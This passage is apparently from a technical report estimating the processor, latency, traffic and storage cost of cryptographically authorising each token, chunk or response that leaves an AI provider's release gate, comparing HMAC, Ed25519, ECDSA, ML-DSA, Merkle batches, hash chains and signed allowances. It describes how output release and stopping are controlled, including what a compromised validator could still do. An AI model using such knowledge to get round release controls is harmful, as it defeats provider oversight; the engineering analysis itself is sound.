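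Approving whole responses adds little overhead but works poorly with streaming. If the validator waits to hash the complete response, the customer sees nothing for 10 seconds. If it approves the response in advance, up to 10 seconds of output may leave after the provider decides to stop it, unless the gate keeps checking the epoch. Approving single tokens allows the quickest stop but gives the validator almost nothing to judge at a time. Approving chunks is a compromise between stopping quickly and giving the validator enough to judge.

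### Processor time

In published benchmarks, the common signature methods are within a factor of about two of each other in speed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) timed Ed25519 and P-256, the usual curve for ECDSA, on a 256-byte message. In the first of its four test environments, a Go program took 28 microseconds (µs) to make an Ed25519 signature and 65 µs to check it. Daiwa Institute of Research's *Supplementary Material for Proof of Concept Conducted at Daiwa Securities Group* (2026) gives averages for P-256 and the post-quantum method ML-DSA-44 from 999 runs on a c7i.large, a small rented Amazon server.

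The credential benchmark timed SHA-256 but not HMAC, so the HMAC figure here is a rough estimate. SHA-256 processes a 256-byte message as five 64-byte blocks, including padding, and took about 2 µs in the slowest of three test programs. HMAC on a 200-byte authorisation processes seven blocks, five in the inner hash and two in the outer one, so at that rate it should take about 3 µs. The true figure is probably much lower, because the Go program took less than half a microsecond for the same SHA-256 hash. The validator can also process the two padded-key blocks once and reuse the results, which leaves five blocks per message.

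| Method | Time to make | Time to check | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 | About 3 µs | About 3 µs | Estimated from SHA-256 timings published in November 2026 |
| Ed25519 | 28 µs | 65 µs | Go program, published in November 2026 |
| ECDSA P-256 | 27.6 µs | 80.3 µs | Amazon c7i.large, software from November 2025 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 56.1 µs | 22.0 µs | Amazon c7i.large, software from November 2025 |

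Multiplying the time to make and check one authorisation by the number needed each second gives the share of one processor core that each method would occupy:

| Method | Per token | Per 16-token chunk | Per 500-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 | 6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Ed25519 | 93% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| ECDSA P-256 | 108% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| ML-DSA-44 | 78% | 4.9% | 0.2% |

Signing every token would therefore take about one core. Servers with eight GPUs commonly have around a hundred cores, so the provider could spare one. Signing would also add about 0.1 milliseconds (ms) to the 20 ms the customer already waits between tokens. Latacora's warning that public-key cryptography is much slower is right as a ratio, since Ed25519 takes about 15 times as much processor time as HMAC here. But processor time alone isn't a strong reason to avoid signing each token, and it is hardly a reason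 at all to avoid signing chunks or whole responses.

Timings vary with hardware and software. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in Australian Real-Time Payment Infrastructure* (2026) reports 64 µs to make an ML-DSA-44 signature on an Intel Xeon 8375C and 128 µs on Amazon's Graviton3. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) reports slower times still, 185 µs to sign and 46 µs to check, which would raise the processor load of signing every token to 2.3 cores. By the same benchmark, a validator that used ECDSA and ML-DSA-44 together, as it might during the move to post-quantum methods, would need 2.9 cores to sign every token but only 0.6% of a core to sign every response.

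ML-DSA's signing time also varies from one signature to the next. The signer discards any attempt that would reveal something about the private key and tries again, so some signatures need several attempts. In Daiwa's test, a quarter took less than 35 µs and a quarter took more than 69 µs. In *quantum-safe* (2026), a benchmark of a Python library, the slowest 5% of signatures with the larger ML-DSA-65 took at least 2.6 times the median. Four threads signed only 2.6 times as fast as one in the same benchmark, so four cores may not sign four times as fast as one.

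SLH-DSA is the more cautious choice for a ten-year record, but it is far too slow for signing individual releases. In the blockchain benchmark, the variant with the smallest signatures reached only 3.58 transactions a second, or about 280 ms each. Even at one signature per response, the server would need more than five cores. The provider can still use SLH-DSA to sign the auditor's list once a day.

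### Which key locations can keep up

The figures so far are for keys in ordinary server memory, where one core can make about 35,000 Ed25519 signatures a second. A TEE uses the same processor, so signing there should be roughly as fast once the key is inside, although none of these benchmarks ran in one.

A TPM is slower by several orders of magnitude. In their 2026 tests, Sambrook and Sovio measured an Infineon SLB9670 TPM, which took 341 ms to sign with RSA-2048, an older public-key method, when a session was already open. It took 1,343 ms when the program had to open a session first. SoftHSM, their software stand-in for an HSM, took about 1 ms and 44 ms in the same two cases.

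They also tested what happens when several AI agents request signatures at the same time:

| Agents | SoftHSM: average wait | SoftHSM: requests a second | TPM: average wait | TPM: requests a second | TPM: failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 ms | 3.72 | 1.3 s | 0.44 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 61 ms | 13.51 | 6.0 s | 0.47 | 0 of 25 |
| 10 | 77 ms | 19.48 | 10.9 s | 0.20 | 1 of 50 |
| 20 | 169 ms | 19.45 | 31.1 s | 0.27 | 67 of 100 |

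With one agent, the average waits are close to the time it takes to open a session and then sign. A validator that kept its session open would probably be faster, but this TPM would still limit it to about three RSA signatures a second. The throughput figures seem to include start-up time, because an agent that waits 46 ms per request could make over 20 requests a second, not 3.72.

The 67 failures occurred because requests queued for so long that the agents' 300-second sessions expired or ran out of quota first, not because signatures were faulty. Release authorisations would expire sooner, since those in the partner's example last 30 seconds and the average wait with 20 agents was 31 seconds.

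An elliptic-curve key might help. On Daiwa's server, P-256 signed about ten times as fast as RSA-2048. If that ratio held inside the TPM, the TPM could make about 29 signatures a second, enough for one server's responses but not for its chunks. Sambrook and Sovio didn't report a timing for an elliptic-curve key.

Their optional check by a second language model was slower than the SoftHSM signature that followed it. The check handled about 0.8 requests a second however many agents were waiting, and with 20 agents the average wait reached 23.6 seconds. They intend the system for rare, valuable signatures, such as those on contracts and software, and rule out using it for every request to a busy service.

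HSMs range from small USB devices that make a dozen or so signatures a second to network appliances rated at tens of thousands. The provider therefore has to test its chosen method on the HSM it plans to buy.

A cloud key-management service sets its own limits. AWS's *Request quotas* gives the default number of calls a second that one account may make in one region:

| Type of key | Calls a second |
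|---|---|
| HMAC and other symmetric keys | 10,000 in most regions, 20,000 in six, including Frankfurt, and 100,000 in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland |
| Elliptic-curve keys | 1,000 |
| ML-DSA keys | 1,000 |

AWS (2024) raised the limit for elliptic-curve keys from 500 to 1,000 in July of that year. ML-DSA keys became available in June 2025, and AWS (2025) recommends them for uses that include digital content whose signatures must stay valid for several years. The auditor's list is content of this kind.

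Making and checking a tag both count towards the HMAC limit. If the validator and the gate each called the service for every token, one server would make 20,000 calls a second, twice the limit in most regions. With elliptic-curve keys, the gate can check signatures itself with the public key, so only the validator has to call the service. The limit of 1,000 calls a second is still too low for signing every token, but it covers the responses from 50 servers, or the chunks from one server but not two. AWS will consider raising these limits on request.

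Amazon will not raise the limit of 1,800 calls a second for keys that customers keep in a CloudHSM key store, which is backed by their own HSMs in its cloud. The limit covers encryption and related operations but not signatures or MACs, so it is a poor guide to how fast the HSMs can sign.

The HMAC limit also covers other work in the same account, including the calls Amazon's storage service makes to the key service when it encrypts or decrypts the customer's files. A burst of releases could therefore slow access to stored files, and heavy file traffic could delay releases. A provider can avoid this by running its validators in a separate account, since AWS counts each call against the account that makes it.

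Calls also take time and cost money. In Daiwa's tests, a message between two of Amazon's data-centre zones and its reply took about 1 ms, more than ten times as long as making and checking an Ed25519 signature locally. Amazon's list prices in 2025 were $0.03 for 10,000 HMAC calls and $0.15 for 10,000 elliptic-curve signatures. At those prices, one server running all day would cost:

| Key service does | Per token | Per chunk | Per response |
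|---|---|---|---|
| Making and checking HMAC tags | $5,184 | $324 | $10 |
| Making elliptic-curve signatures | $12,960, if AWS raised the limit | $810 | $26 |

The provider can avoid almost all of these calls by using the protected key only to set up a temporary one. At the start of each epoch, the key service or TPM could sign the public half of a new key pair that the validator holds in a TEE. The validator would then sign releases with the private half, as fast as with a key in ordinary memory. An attacker who broke into the TEE could copy the temporary key, but the gates would reject it after the epoch ended.

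### Traffic and storage

A token of English text is about four bytes long, so almost any proof attached to a single token is larger than the token itself. An HMAC-SHA-256 tag is 32 bytes and an Ed25519 signature is 64. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) lists 64 bytes for a P-256 signature, 2,420 for ML-DSA-44 and 7,856 for the small variant of SLH-DSA. The common encoding of P-256 signatures adds a few bytes, and Daiwa measured encoded signatures of 69 to 72 bytes.

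| Added data, compared with the text it covers | Per token (4 bytes) | Per chunk (64 bytes) | Per response (2,000 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC tag | 800% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Ed25519 signature | 1,600% | 100% | 3.2% |
| ML-DSA-44 signature | 60,500% | 3,780% | 121% |

These percentages are large mainly because text is so small. The server outputs only 40 kilobytes of text a second. An ML-DSA-44 signature on every token would add 24.2 megabytes a second, or 194 megabits, which a data-centre network can carry easily. If the authorisations travel only between the validator and the gate, the customer never receives them.

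Signatures sent to customers are more of a burden. A customer who received 50 ML-DSA-44 signatures a second would need almost a megabit a second of extra capacity for a few words of text. An ordinary internet packet carries up to about 1,460 bytes, too few for one signature, so every token would need two packets. If the network lost either one, the customer's program couldn't check the token until that packet was resent.

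Storing the signatures is a bigger burden than sending them. One server that signed every token with ML-DSA-44 would produce about 2.1 terabytes of signatures a day. Signing only whole responses would produce 4.2 gigabytes, slightly more than the text itself.

The partner's log-probability responses are larger than text, so the overhead is proportionally smaller. If each token comes with 20 alternatives of 8 bytes each, it carries 160 bytes of data, and an Ed25519 signature on every token would add 40%. The other fields of the authorisation, perhaps 200 bytes, would add more than the signature. For a stream, the validator can send the fixed fields once, then only the position, length and hash of each chunk.

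### Signing a batch of 1,024 releases

When a slow or expensive key limits the system, one signature can cover many releases. A Merkle tree does this by combining their hashes in pairs. For 1,024 authorisations, it works like this:

1. The validator hashes each authorisation, which gives 1,024 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. It repeats this until, after ten rounds, only one hash remains, called the root.
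3. It signs the root.
4. For each authorisation, it supplies the ten hashes that a checker needs to recompute the root, one for each round.
5. The checker recomputes the root and checks the signature on it.

The ten hashes take up 320 bytes. With an Ed25519 signature, the full proof is 384 bytes, six times the size of the signature alone. A Merkle tree therefore saves signing work but increases the traffic to a recipient who needs only one release from the batch. A gate that receives all 1,024 authorisations doesn't need these proofs, because it can rebuild the tree and check a single signature.

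Building the tree offsets some of the processor time saved by signing only once. It takes 2,047 hashes, or about 4 ms at the slowest SHA-256 speed above, compared with 29 ms for 1,024 separate Ed25519 signatures. The tree helps much more if the key is in a TPM or a cloud key service, because the number of signing calls falls from 1,024 to one.

But the first authorisation in a batch has to wait for the last. At 10,000 authorisations a second, a batch of 1,024 fills in 102 ms, so the average wait is 51 ms. At 625 a second, the batch takes 1.6 seconds to fill. At 20 a second, it takes 51 seconds, so with the 30-second expiry, the earliest authorisations would expire before the validator signed them.

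The validator should therefore close each batch after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of items. If it signs every 50 ms, it makes 20 signatures a second whatever the load, and each authorisation waits 25 ms on average. A batch then covers about 500 tokens, 31 chunks or one response. Even the TPM could sign the batches if they closed every half second, though releases would wait about 0.6 seconds on average, including signing time.

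Batching delays a stream without reducing its speed, because the model keeps generating tokens while earlier ones wait. The customer sees text arrive slightly later and a little less evenly. The validator can stop a response partway by leaving the response's next chunk out of the batch. It can't remove a chunk from a batch it has already signed, so the gate must still check the epoch before sending.

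The validator should put one label in front of authorisations and another in front of joined hashes, so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as an authorisation. It should also include a random value in each authorisation. Otherwise, a customer whose proof contains the hash of somebody else's authorisation could guess a short output, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

### Chaining hashes through a stream

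A running hash ties the chunks of one response together. The validator starts with the response's number and the first chunk, then includes each result in the next hash:

h₁ = H(response number, chunk 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, chunk 2)

A 500-token response has 32 chunks, so a signature on the final hash, h₃₂, covers all of them in order. Changing, removing or swapping any chunk would change that hash. This requires one short hash per chunk and one signature per response.

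This adds no delay, but, as in Sharif's design, the signature arrives too late to authorise the release. The gate needs another check, such as a MAC on each chunk, to decide whether that chunk may leave.

The validator can also sign at intervals. If it signs after every eight chunks, it makes four signatures per response, or 80 a second for the whole server, and the customer never has more than about 2.6 seconds of unsigned text.

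If the provider stops a response after chunk 12, the validator should sign h₁₂ along with the number 12 and the word "stopped". The signature gives the customer proof of the part they received and lets their program distinguish a deliberate stop from a broken connection or an attacker cutting off the end.

If the response were already complete, the validator could reverse the chain by working backwards from the end, putting the hash of each chunk in the one before it and signing only the first. The customer could then check every chunk on arrival. This doesn't work while the model is still writing, because the first chunk depends on all the later ones.

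### Signing an allowance and spending it with MACs

Das permits one authorisation to cover a batch if it fixes the model, recipient, kind of output, quantity and period. A signature can create such an allowance and cheap MACs can then spend it. For instance, the security officer could approve all of the partner's 100 responses with one signature:

1. The officer signs an allowance for 100 log-probability responses of at most 500 tokens each, from Model A to the partner, through gate 17, during epoch 7.
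2. Gate 17 checks the signature once and records a balance of 100.
3. When a worker starts a response, the gate reduces the balance by one and sets a limit of 500 tokens for that response.
4. For each chunk, the validator computes an HMAC tag over the allowance's number, the response's number and the chunk's position, length and hash.
5. The gate checks the tag, subtracts the chunk's length from the limit and sends the chunk.

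The computation is almost the same as for MACs alone, about 0.4% of a core for one server's chunks. Macaroons, a related design, were already fast enough in 2014, when Birgisson and colleagues measured 19 µs to create one and 70 µs to check one in Node.js, a server-side JavaScript runtime.

A compromised validator could choose which responses use up the allowance, but it couldn't raise the limit of 100 without the officer's private key. This holds only if the gate itself keeps the balance, in a record that survives a restart and nobody can roll back. The gate saves that record once per response, 20 times a second, and counts the tokens within each response in memory. If the gate crashes partway through a response, it should count the whole response as used.

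The validator can stop a response by withholding the tag for the next chunk, so at most one more chunk leaves. The officer's signature shows the auditor only the maximum the officer approved. To show what the gate sent, the validator also has to sign the running hash at the end of each response.

| Method | Signatures | Average wait before a chunk can leave | How the provider stops a response |
|---|---|---|---|
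| A signature on every chunk | 32 per response | About 0.1 ms | The validator doesn't sign the next chunk |
| A Merkle batch every 50 ms | 20 a second for the whole server | 25 ms | The validator leaves the next chunk out |
| A running hash signed at the end | 1 per response | None | The gate needs a separate check |
| A signed allowance spent with MACs | 1 per 100 responses | Less than 0.01 ms | The validator withholds the next tag |

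### The missing production measurements

All these totals come from multiplying results from separate benchmarks, and a real serving system could behave differently. Das calls the overhead of his design on such a system "genuinely unmeasured". Neither the draft nor its code includes a test with vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, three widely used programs for running language models. The code's benchmark times only Python and the SQLite database on one machine, and Das warns against using it to predict production speed.

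He also argues that a production system could combine the steps in his sequence, run them in parallel or carry them out in a GPU's firmware or a network card. That is plausible, but he gives no figure for the delay in such a system.

The closest measured comparison is the Australian study of payments, in which ML-DSA-44 signatures took at most about 0.71% of the total time of a simulated transaction. But a payment passes through several banks' systems and takes far longer than the 20 ms between two tokens, so the result supports signing each response better than it supports signing each token.

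Other parts of a release gate may be slower than the cryptography. If the validator saved a durable record for every token, it would make 10,000 protected writes a second, and a write that waits for a disk can take longer than a signature. Workers may also have to copy each output from the GPU to the gate, and releases that share an allowance may have to wait for one another.

A fair test would run the same model on the same server several times: without a gate, with a gate that checks the allowance but uses no cryptography, and then with each mechanism in turn. Comparing the runs would separate the cost of the cryptography from the cost of everything else. Das lists many of the quantities that such a test should report, including throughput, added delay, how busy the GPUs are and the cost of failures. A provider would need at least these results:

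- tokens a second at low, normal and full load, and the share of time the GPUs spend waiting
- the time until the first token and the gaps between later ones, including the slowest 1%
- the same figures when many requests compete for one allowance, and when each customer has a separate one
- the number of tokens that still leave after the provider revokes an approval in mid-response
- what happens when the validator crashes or the key service starts refusing calls, and how long recovery takes

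The report should also state the hardware, the location of the keys, the size of each authorisation and how much output it covers. Das points out that a result for whole responses isn't comparable with one for chunks. The difference can reverse a conclusion. A key service that allows 1,000 signatures a second can serve 50 of these servers if they sign each response, but only one if they sign each chunk.
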